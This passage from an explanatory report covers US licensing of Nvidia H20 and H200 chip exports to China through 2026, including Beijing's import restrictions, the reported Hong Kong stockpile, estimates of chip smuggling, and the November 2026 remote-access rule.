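The approvals also raised doubts about how well customers were checked. Alibaba and Tencent are both on the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies. Mast's committee objected to their approval and said some of Nvidia's applications relied on firms that might be fronts for chip smuggling. A New York Times investigation, summarized in Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), found that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing company called New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. New Matrix had an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted Chinese firm. The empty office should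 have prompted two checks that BIS had recommended in its May 2025 guidance, on who owned a customer and whether an order fitted its business.

### Pressure to approve

In the months before November 2026, Kessler pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people quoted anonymously in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Two of them said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026).

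Commerce can overrule another department without breaking the rules. Under an executive order from 1995, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications alongside Commerce. If they disagree, a Commerce official chairs the committee that considers the case and makes the decision. The other departments can then appeal to more senior committees and finally to the president. If Kessler used this process, the other departments were heard and overruled. But if staff approved licenses without it, they removed the main outside check on a policy that depends on judging each sale on its merits.

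Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, cite anonymous sources who said that Trump had three times approved new curbs on Nvidia's sales to China and that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had stalled them. If the sources are right, the Commerce Department was more eager to allow the sales than other parts of the government, including the president.

### What Congress tried to change

Three bills would limit the administration's freedom to set these terms.

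| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require notice to Congress before AI chips go to China and other adversaries, and let Congress block the sale | Passed a House committee in January 2026; added to the Senate's 2027 defense bill in July |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China | Passed the Senate in October 2025 as part of the 2026 defense bill; left out of the final law |
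| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location | Introduced in May 2025 |

Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill, AI OVERWATCH, by 42 votes to 2, despite opposition from within the White House. Mast said his goal was to have "no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026). Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported in January that supporters were also seeking more money for BIS, whose budget was set to reach $235 million.

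The power to block sales would be limited. Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing legislation, which the president can veto. Congress would therefore need two-thirds of both chambers to stop a sale the president wanted. The advance notice might have more effect, because Congress would learn of each sale beforehand, whereas Mast published the records six months after the approvals.

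Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so adding a measure to it is one of the surest ways to get that measure enacted, but the two chambers must first agree on a single text. By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee, as Cooper and Burke (2026) note in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The GAIN AI Act got further in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final text.

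BIS then put much of GAIN AI's purpose into the January rule as the condition on US supply, but BIS can waive or rewrite its own condition, while a statute would bind it. The Chip Security Act would add a check after the sale. The January rule requires exporters to describe a buyer's security before the sale, but not to show afterward that the chips are still where the buyer said they would be.

### Nvidia stops shipping

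On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" China licensed data center products from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion of these products in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the value declared at the border matched those sales, the 25 percent tariff would have raised about $600 million in three months, many times what the H20 deal could have brought in.

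Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

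## How many of the licensed chips did China take?

Chinese companies took only a small part of what Washington approved. Judging by its revenue, Nvidia had sold them at most about 130,000 H200s by late October 2026, and press reports indicate that only tens of thousands were in mainland China. BIS had approved more than 879,000 AI chips by May. H20 sales were even weaker, at about 4,000 chips in the first quarter after licensing began. The main obstacle both times was the Chinese government, which discouraged or blocked purchases that Chinese companies wanted to make.

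### How Beijing turned against the H20

On July 15, 2025, just after Nvidia announced that licenses were coming, Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

On July 31, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia over alleged "back doors" in the H20. These would be hidden features that let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features in exported chips, which the Chip Security Act would in effect require. The agency published no technical evidence, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

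In August, Chinese officials began pressing local companies, especially those with government ties, to stop buying Nvidia's chips, according to *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* (Gordon, 2025). This was still advice at that stage, and a private company could in principle place an order.

In September, Beijing extended its objections beyond the H20. The Cyberspace Administration reportedly told large technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker Nvidia product that was designed for China and needed no US license. The same month, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken antitrust law in connection with its 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. Gordon notes that officials were also asking whether Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers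 by complying with US export controls. US law required Nvidia to comply, so it had little defense against such a charge.

By October, Chinese customs officers at major ports were reportedly checking chip shipments to make sure companies had stopped importing Nvidia's China-only products. They also looked for smuggled chips that US rules barred from China, which for a time helped enforce US export controls.

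Nvidia's results show the effect. The chip counts in the table are rough and assume a price of $12,000 per H20.

| Quarter ended | H20 sales to China | Approximate chips | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion | 380,000 | No license needed until April 9 |
| July 27, 2025 | None | 0 | US license requirement in force |
| October 26, 2025 | About $50 million | 4,000 | US licenses available, Beijing opposed |

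The zero in the middle row is mostly due to Washington, which promised licenses less than two weeks before the quarter ended. Fortune (2025) reports that Nvidia sold some of its H20 stock outside China that quarter, for a benefit of $180 million.

The October figure is the one that reflects Beijing's campaign. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought H20 sales could reach $5 billion that quarter if geopolitical issues eased, so Nvidia evidently had chips to sell. It sold one percent of that. In Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China.

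Another possible obstacle was the 15 percent payment to the US government. Nvidia had warned investors that any request for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits, and it might have preferred to wait for a written rule. But AMD faced the same terms, and its MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025 were nearly eight times Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October. So the payment didn't make licensed sales impossible. AMD's sales suggest that Beijing's pressure fell more heavily on Nvidia's chips than on American chips in general.

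### The H200: blocked, then rationed

The H200 was a much better offer, but Beijing at first refused it too. In January 2026, the week the US rule took effect, Chinese customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country. Other officials told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. At the end of the month, Beijing reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent conditional permission to buy more than 400,000 H200s between them, but few arrived.

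Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, which cites the Financial Times. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

On July 14, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that a "very small quantity" of H200s and equivalent chips had shipped under the licenses, and called it "trivial". *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement covered both mainland China and Hong Kong. Kessler had a reason to play the number down, since the committee's chairman was a leading critic of the sales, but Nvidia's results support him. Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings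 Call* (2026) that H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of data center revenue in the quarter to July 26. That revenue was $89 billion, so the shipments were worth less than $890 million.

By then Beijing was easing its near-total block. According to The Information, officials told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek in July that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. It reported that approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips and that officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference.

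The first sizable deliveries came soon afterward. Tom's Hardware reported on August 19 that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. At $25,000 each, those 20,000 chips would be worth $500 million, which is within Kress's 1 percent even if they all arrived before the quarter ended. One person quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report, said that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each by early November. Even if "several" means six, the total is about 60,000 chips. Small numbers also came in through intermediaries and indirect routes.

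BIS had approved 75,000 Nvidia chips each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, so 10,000 H200s on the mainland was less than a seventh of any one company's approved amount.

### The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong

The same report cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Chips can be held there without entering the mainland market because China treats Hong Kong as a separate customs territory. US export controls treat it as part of China, so shipping an H200 there still requires an American license.

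Beijing had also directed buyers to Hong Kong. According to Tom's Hardware, the government wanted companies to keep most of their licensed chips off the mainland, but Hong Kong does not have the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, before counting cooling or the rest of the servers. Most of the chips in Hong Kong were therefore probably idle.

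The size of this stock is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue. The company sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to October 25, out of total data center revenue that Nvidia put at $107.6 billion. It did not publish a unit price, but $25,000 per H200 is a reasonable guess:

$2.4 billion ÷ $25,000 = 96,000 chips

At $20,000 per chip, the estimate would be 120,000 chips, and at $30,000 it would be 80,000. Selling 600,000 chips at $25,000 each would have brought Nvidia $15 billion in revenue.

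Sales in other quarters were too small to bring the total to 600,000 chips. The quarter to July adds fewer than 36,000, and Kessler's testimony allows for very few before that, so the total is at most about 132,000. Nvidia also couldn't have booked the missing revenue later, because the Reuters report appeared only twelve days after the October quarter ended, and Nvidia's forecast for the following quarter included no licensed Hopper sales to China. A lower price is also an unlikely explanation. If all the revenue from both quarters had paid for 600,000 chips, each would have cost about $5,500, which is implausible for a chip in such demand.

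The most likely explanation is that Nvidia still owned most of the chips. A company normally counts goods as inventory until a customer takes control of them, and only then records the revenue. In August, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, most of them built for Chinese customers. Adding the 96,000 chips that Nvidia seems to have sold in the October quarter gives 596,000, very close to the Reuters figure. The two reports could well describe largely the same chips, though the match is partly luck because some of the chips Nvidia sold had gone on to the mainland.

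Nvidia could have afforded to hold that many. If an H200 costs a quarter of its price to make, in line with the company's overall gross margin of 75 percent, 500,000 of them would be about $3.1 billion of inventory, and Nvidia reported $32 billion of inventory at the end of July. Kress attributed the recent increase to preparations for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, and did not mention a stock of H200s for China.

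One difficulty with this explanation is that Tom's Hardware did not say where Nvidia was keeping its 500,000 chips. If they had already been in Hong Kong in mid-July, Kessler's testimony would have been badly wrong. For the explanation to hold otherwise, they would have had to move there between July and early November.

The other difficulty is the cost and paperwork of moving the chips. The 25 percent tariff on 500,000 chips declared at $25,000 each would have added $3.1 billion, which Nvidia would have paid without knowing whether Beijing would admit them. Nvidia would also have needed licenses for nearly all of them. BIS had approved 879,000 chips by May, but at least 150,000 were AMD's, leaving at most about 730,000 for Nvidia. A stock of 600,000 would have used more than four-fifths of that. Nvidia could have shipped chips for approved buyers and kept ownership until they cleared Chinese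 customs, but that would have been a large risk.

Sales through other companies might account for part of the gap. Nvidia sells many of its chips to firms that build servers, and often invoices a customer in one country for chips that go to another. In the quarter to July 2025, it invoiced customers in Singapore for $10.1 billion of products that it said were "almost always shipped elsewhere", Gordon reports. If a Taiwanese server maker bought H200s and assembled them for Alibaba, Nvidia might not have counted the sale as one to a customer based in China. But Kress's November figure was for licensed products sold "to China", which ought to include such sales. It would also be odd for Nvidia to leave out $12 billion of sales that investors were asking about.

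The count could also be wrong. It comes from two anonymous people, who may have been describing every H200 that Nvidia had built for China, including chips still in Taiwan or the United States. That would remove the problem of the tariff and the licenses, but far fewer than 600,000 chips would then have been in Hong Kong.

Who owns the chips matters more than the exact number. If Chinese companies own them, Nvidia's halt in shipments makes little difference to those companies, and Beijing could increase the number of licensed H200s on the mainland roughly tenfold by opening the border. If Nvidia owns them, it could try to sell them elsewhere, and it says demand for its chips exceeds supply. Nvidia's detailed quarterly filing might settle part of the question, but it was late. Kress said on December 1 that it was nearly complete, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028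 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

### Why did Beijing refuse chips its companies wanted?

Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips. By the end of October 2026, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial market in mainland China, according to one person quoted by AsiaOne. That was about three times the price a year earlier, and over $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. Prices in a small and partly illegal market are higher than most buyers would pay, but they would not have tripled if Chinese chips were a good substitute.

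ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that complied with the export rules. At list prices, the cards would cost more than $35 billion, about fifteen times what Nvidia earned from licensed Hopper sales in its best quarter. These were orders, not deliveries, but the companies probably would not have placed them if they were content with Chinese chips.

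The Chinese government said it distrusted the H20 for security reasons. It had some grounds for suspicion, because members of the US Congress openly wanted exported chips to report their location. Security concerns fit the August 2025 advice, which singled out companies with government ties, but they fit the later H200 policy poorly. Beijing allowed leading AI companies to use the H200 for training, which would expose their most valuable models to any back door. Officials who believed the chip was compromised would have had more reason to keep it out of training than out of inference.

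Beijing had better evidence for a related worry, dependence on US chips. In April 2025, the US stopped H20 sales with a letter to Nvidia, without needing a hidden switch. A Chinese company that builds its data centers and software around Nvidia's chips can lose its supply the same way at any time. Lutnick had practically confirmed the danger by saying that the US wanted Chinese developers to be addicted.

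Support for Chinese chipmakers best explains the details of the policy. Beijing allowed some H200 imports for training, where the chip is especially useful and Chinese chips had yet to match it. For inference, where a weaker chip can still do useful work, it told companies to favor domestic processors. This gives AI developers some of what they need most while reserving a large market for Chinese suppliers. The explanation also fits the fact that an economic planning agency issued the approvals, whereas the Cyberspace Administration had led the campaign against the H20.

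AMD's sales are a problem for this account because the MI308 competes with Chinese inference chips just as the H20 does. If Beijing had only wanted to protect its chipmakers, it should have blocked both. Perhaps AMD's sales were too small to matter, or Nvidia was the more useful target because it dominated the market and had much more influence in Washington.

Bargaining could explain why Beijing refused the H20, but if it was bargaining for the H200, it should have accepted that chip in January 2026. Refusing the H20 did seem to work, since Washington offered the far better H200 about four months after the first licenses. The antitrust case against Nvidia gave Beijing something else to trade, and Gordon notes that China has often used such cases to retaliate against US export controls. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips or for the tools to make its own, but by that reasoning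 almost any refusal would count as evidence of bargaining.

Chinese leaders reportedly found Lutnick's remarks insulting, which may have affected the timing of the summons, only sixteen days after the interview. But offense does not explain well why the import limits were still in place more than a year later, when the chip on offer was no longer Nvidia's fourth best. The remarks probably did more damage by making dependence on American chips look like a US plan, which strengthened the officials who already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips.

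Dependence on US chips and support for domestic industry together explain most of what Beijing did with the H200, including why it sent chips to Hong Kong instead of turning them away. A stock across the border could protect China against a shortage of domestic chips without taking customers from Chinese chipmakers in the meantime. How much protection it gave depended on who owned the chips.

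## How else did Chinese developers get US computing power?

Chinese developers also used smuggled American chips and rented chips in data centers outside China. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is about five times the processing performance of all the H200s Nvidia had sold to China under license by late October 2026. Renting was largely legal until November 19, 2026, and it let Chinese companies use Blackwell chips they could not legally buy.

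### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Analysts convert a chip into this unit by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's (ChinaTalk, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*). An H200 counts as one H100 and a B200 as at least 2.3.

Epoch combined two estimates. For the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors or journalists alleged had gone missing or left legal channels in cases from 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents in total. It then lowered the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China, and raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000.

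For the second estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sold. Based on press investigations, it assumed that 38 to 150 sellers operated in 2024 and that each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After Epoch allowed for buyers who arranged their own imports, the median was 700,000. Epoch gave the higher estimate less weight, but the combined figure of 660,000 is still closer to it because both estimates have a long tail of very high values.

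The first estimate depends mostly on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch's central assumption is a quarter. If the share were a tenth, the estimate would be two and a half times as high, and if it were half, the estimate would halve. Nobody has measured this share for chips, so Epoch relied partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two earlier estimates were lower. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated how many chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

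| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but this only weakly confirms the estimates, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch modeled its count of sellers on the CNAS method.

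Customs data provide more independent evidence on smuggling. A September 2026 analysis on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that the US restricts, so importers had little reason to hide them from Chinese customs for most of that period. At the prices in known cases, roughly $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the gap may not be due to smuggling, because trade statistics also differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods passing through a third country.

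### Did legal sales reduce smuggling?

Supporters of licensed sales can argue that companies with a legal supplier have less reason to buy from smugglers, and some evidence from 2025 supports this. In the three months after Washington restricted the H20, smugglers brought about $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation summarized in Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington promised H20 licenses in July. Epoch could not tell whether demand recovered after Beijing blocked the H20.

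Black-market buyers most wanted the B200, which no license covered. Legal H200s could replace smuggled H100s and H200s, but they were a poor substitute for the B200, which is more than twice as fast. Beijing's import limits also kept most companies from getting H200s legally.

### The main prosecutions

In the largest case, the Justice Department has charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of its servers containing Nvidia chips to China through another company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of them reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch counts the whole scheme as 141,000 H100-equivalents but allows that only half of the servers may have arrived.

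On December 8, 2025, the same day as Trump's H200 announcement, the Justice Department unsealed a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling, and prosecutors charged two other men. The $160 million includes chips that the defendants tried but failed to get to China. Based on the plea agreement, Epoch counts only 1,776 chips as having arrived, worth about $44 million at $25,000 each.

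Supermicro and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on Epoch's list. About nine-tenths of the documented total therefore rests on two sets of allegations that no court had tested when Epoch published its estimate in April 2026. The list's ten other entries include two that involve thousands of H100s each.

It is also hard to know who ended up with the chips. Blacklisted Chinese universities obtained Nvidia chips, according to procurement records described in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026). The records don't necessarily reveal how the chips entered China, but they reached buyers that BIS had specifically tried to exclude.

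### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centers in Southeast Asia, and was for a time one of Nvidia's bigger customers. Bloomberg reported that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inspections found servers with about 86,000. Epoch counts the missing 50,000, most of them B200s, as 111,000 H100-equivalents, but says it is possible that none went to China.

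According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Commerce began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, while Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang, who used to run the company. The Justice Department then took over a criminal investigation. Singapore's government has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia.

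On November 23, 2026, BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List blacklist. American suppliers now need a license to sell them anything covered by US export controls, and applications face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS did not say they had diverted any chips. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

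In December, prosecutors charged the head of a Chinese electronics company with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reports. The company worked with Megaspeed.

The US blacklisted Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. Four departments had wanted the blacklisting for months, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "commerce has the pen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The case became much harder to postpone in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with Alice Huang. Nvidia's board reinstated him on the day of the blacklisting.

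### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they couldn't buy

According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in January 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Using a chip in Malaysia from China therefore did not count as exporting it to China. Alibaba faced a presumption of denial if it tried to buy H200s for its own data center in Singapore, but it could rent faster chips from another company nearby. The main exceptions were for military-intelligence and weapons uses and for blacklisted customers.

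Rental also avoided the obstacle that had held up the licensed H200s, because rented chips never passed through Chinese customs.

Press reports describe three large arrangements for Chinese companies to use Blackwell chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had gained access to about 2,300 chips in Indonesia. In December, the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using a large share of a 15,000-chip site in Japan. In March 2026, the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. The conversions in the table assume that every chip has a TPP of 36,000, the lower figure for the B200.

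| Company | Location | Blackwell chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | Jakarta | 2,300 | 5,200 |
| Tencent | Osaka | Up to 15,000 | Up to 34,000 |
| ByteDance | Malaysia | 36,000 (planned) | 82,000 |

Together, these arrangements could provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, close to that of all the H200s Nvidia sold China under license. ByteDance's project would have about eight times the processing performance of the roughly 10,000 H200s the company had received by August 2026.

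The amount of rented computing power is much less certain than the amount smuggled, because lawful contracts don't lead to indictments and Epoch left rented chips out of its estimate. Megaspeed's 86,000 installed chips would add about 190,000 H100-equivalents if they were the same mix of models as the missing ones. Adding the three deals gives about 310,000. This total is rough because some of Megaspeed's capacity may have served customers outside China, ByteDance's figure was a plan, and smaller or unreported contracts would raise it. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses this computing power unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

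### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS closed much of this route with the rule that also formally rescinded most of the AI diffusion rule. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere abroad if it knows that the data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS still does not treat rental itself as an export.

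At 15,832 TPP each, the threshold is about 760 H200s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 758

For B200s, the same calculation gives 300 to 333 chips. INF Tech's site in Jakarta had about seven times that many.

The threshold allows enough computing power for ordinary business use but far too little to train a leading model. If 758 H200s ran at 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable rate for a large training run, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. They would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, the level at which the diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights.

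A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 H200s from each of several data centers. To prevent this, BIS counts "linked" data centers as one. According to Morrison Foerster, data centers are linked if they are networked to share resources and balance work as a unified whole. The rule stops companies from splitting up training, the most important use, because chips training one model must constantly exchange results. It is less effective against inference, because separate sites can serve different users without being linked.

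A license requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. If an operator in Thailand bought chips for local customers and later turned them over to a Chinese company, the change of use would need a license once it passed the threshold.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to operators that need new Nvidia chips every year or two, but less so to those content to keep renting out the chips they have. BIS also made claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable", so operators could also face disputes over past contracts.

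Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt under certain conditions. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok depends on such a system, but its limits may be hard to enforce because the same chips can also train language models.

The new license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is broader because it applies regardless of who will use the chips. Suppliers must file monthly reports for the exemption covering American-headquartered companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Japan is not on the list, so a shipment to a site like Tencent's in Osaka needs a license only if the supplier knows about the Chinese customer. BIS expects suppliers to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, according to Johnson (2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale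 of AI chips abroad*).

### Reactions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Their role surprised specialists. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan's publication. Their role also fits reports that Lutnick had stalled earlier curbs on Nvidia's sales.

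Investors in Malaysia reacted at once, and shares in MN Holdings, a company in the data center business, fell by as much as 19 percent on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expected the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers across Southeast Asia. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) found that the projects most at risk were those that counted on Chinese AI companies as customers. These reactions suggest that Chinese demand was a substantial part of the region's business, but they don't show how many chips it involved.

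The governments of Malaysia and Singapore were more cautious. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply. The country was already considering a law to oversee the use of high-performance chips. Singapore said it was studying the details, according to Garekar's *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026). Both countries have a strong reason to cooperate, because BIS has said it may impose further restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

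The House has passed a bill by Representative Michael Lawler, a Republican, that would extend export controls to remote access. BIS could then restrict a rental contract directly, even if the data center needed no more American chips.

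## Did the sales slow China's own chip industry?

Licensed sales probably did little to slow China's chip industry because they were so small. By late October 2026, Nvidia had sold at most about 130,000 H200s to China, a market that takes about two million AI chips every six months. Chinese chipmakers' sales grew quickly over the same period. Larger Nvidia sales might have had more effect, but only if Chinese chipmakers lacked customers, and most of the evidence suggests that they had too few chips to meet demand.

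### The argument for selling

David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defended the H20 decision on July 15, 2025. He said the US could "deprive Huawei" of sales in China that would help it grow and compete worldwide, according to Wccftech. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the same day that to keep China buying American chips, the US should stay "one step ahead of what they can build", according to Quartz.

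Part of the argument is that Nvidia's sales take revenue from Chinese chipmakers. If Alibaba buys from Nvidia instead of Huawei, Huawei has less to spend on research and places fewer orders with the factories that make its chips.

The answer also depends on software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Developers who switch to CANN have to rewrite and retest their code, but they also find bugs and write tools that make CANN easier for the next developer to use. Huawei loses that help when developers stay on CUDA.

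Jensen Huang compared AI chips with 5G mobile networks in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He said Huawei had a billion phone users in China to itself and used that scale to export its equipment. He expected China to build and export a complete set of AI technology in the same way if American companies stayed out. He also said that China's chip industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30 percent. An industry that doubled every year would catch up with a rival ten times its size growing at 25 percent in about five years, though few industries keep doubling for that long.

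### Customers or chips?

Critics reply that if Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take no business from it, and China ends up with chips from both companies. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, argues that chipmakers are not really competing for customers while everyone is short of computing power and China's capacity to make even much worse chips is severely limited.

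US controls on manufacturing equipment are one cause of that limit. Chinese factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, so their AI chips are larger and less efficient than Nvidia's newest. They are also short of advanced high-bandwidth memory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised these points with Huang in an April 2026 interview, transcribed in thetranscriptdesk's *Jensen Huang*. Huang answered that China had plenty of chips and memory, and enough electricity to make up for its slower chips by connecting more of them.

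Huang's case for selling depends on Huawei having chips to offer, because otherwise Nvidia would have no customers to take from it. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted about 812,000 for 2025. An industry analyst quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) said that Chinese demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in June 2026. Black-market prices for H200 servers had tripled by October, which also suggests a shortage.

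Nvidia's sales could still hurt Huawei during a shortage. Huawei might have to charge less, and it could lose its most useful customers even if it sold the same number of chips. Leading AI developers are useful customers because they would expose more faults in Huawei's software than a local government office would. The prospect of competition could also discourage investment in new factories, although state support reduces that risk.

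Lutnick's plan to stay one step ahead has another difficulty. Chinese developers have little reason to depend on an American chip that is no better than Huawei's, but selling them a much better one gives China computing power it could not have made itself. In July 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) objected that the H20 "significantly outperforms" anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval* reports that by December, US officials had concluded that Huawei's systems were about as powerful as Nvidia's, partly because Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links hundreds of weaker processors. That assessment helped justify the decision to approve H200 exports. The officials compared whole systems while the committee compared chips, so both could be right.

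### Who gained market share

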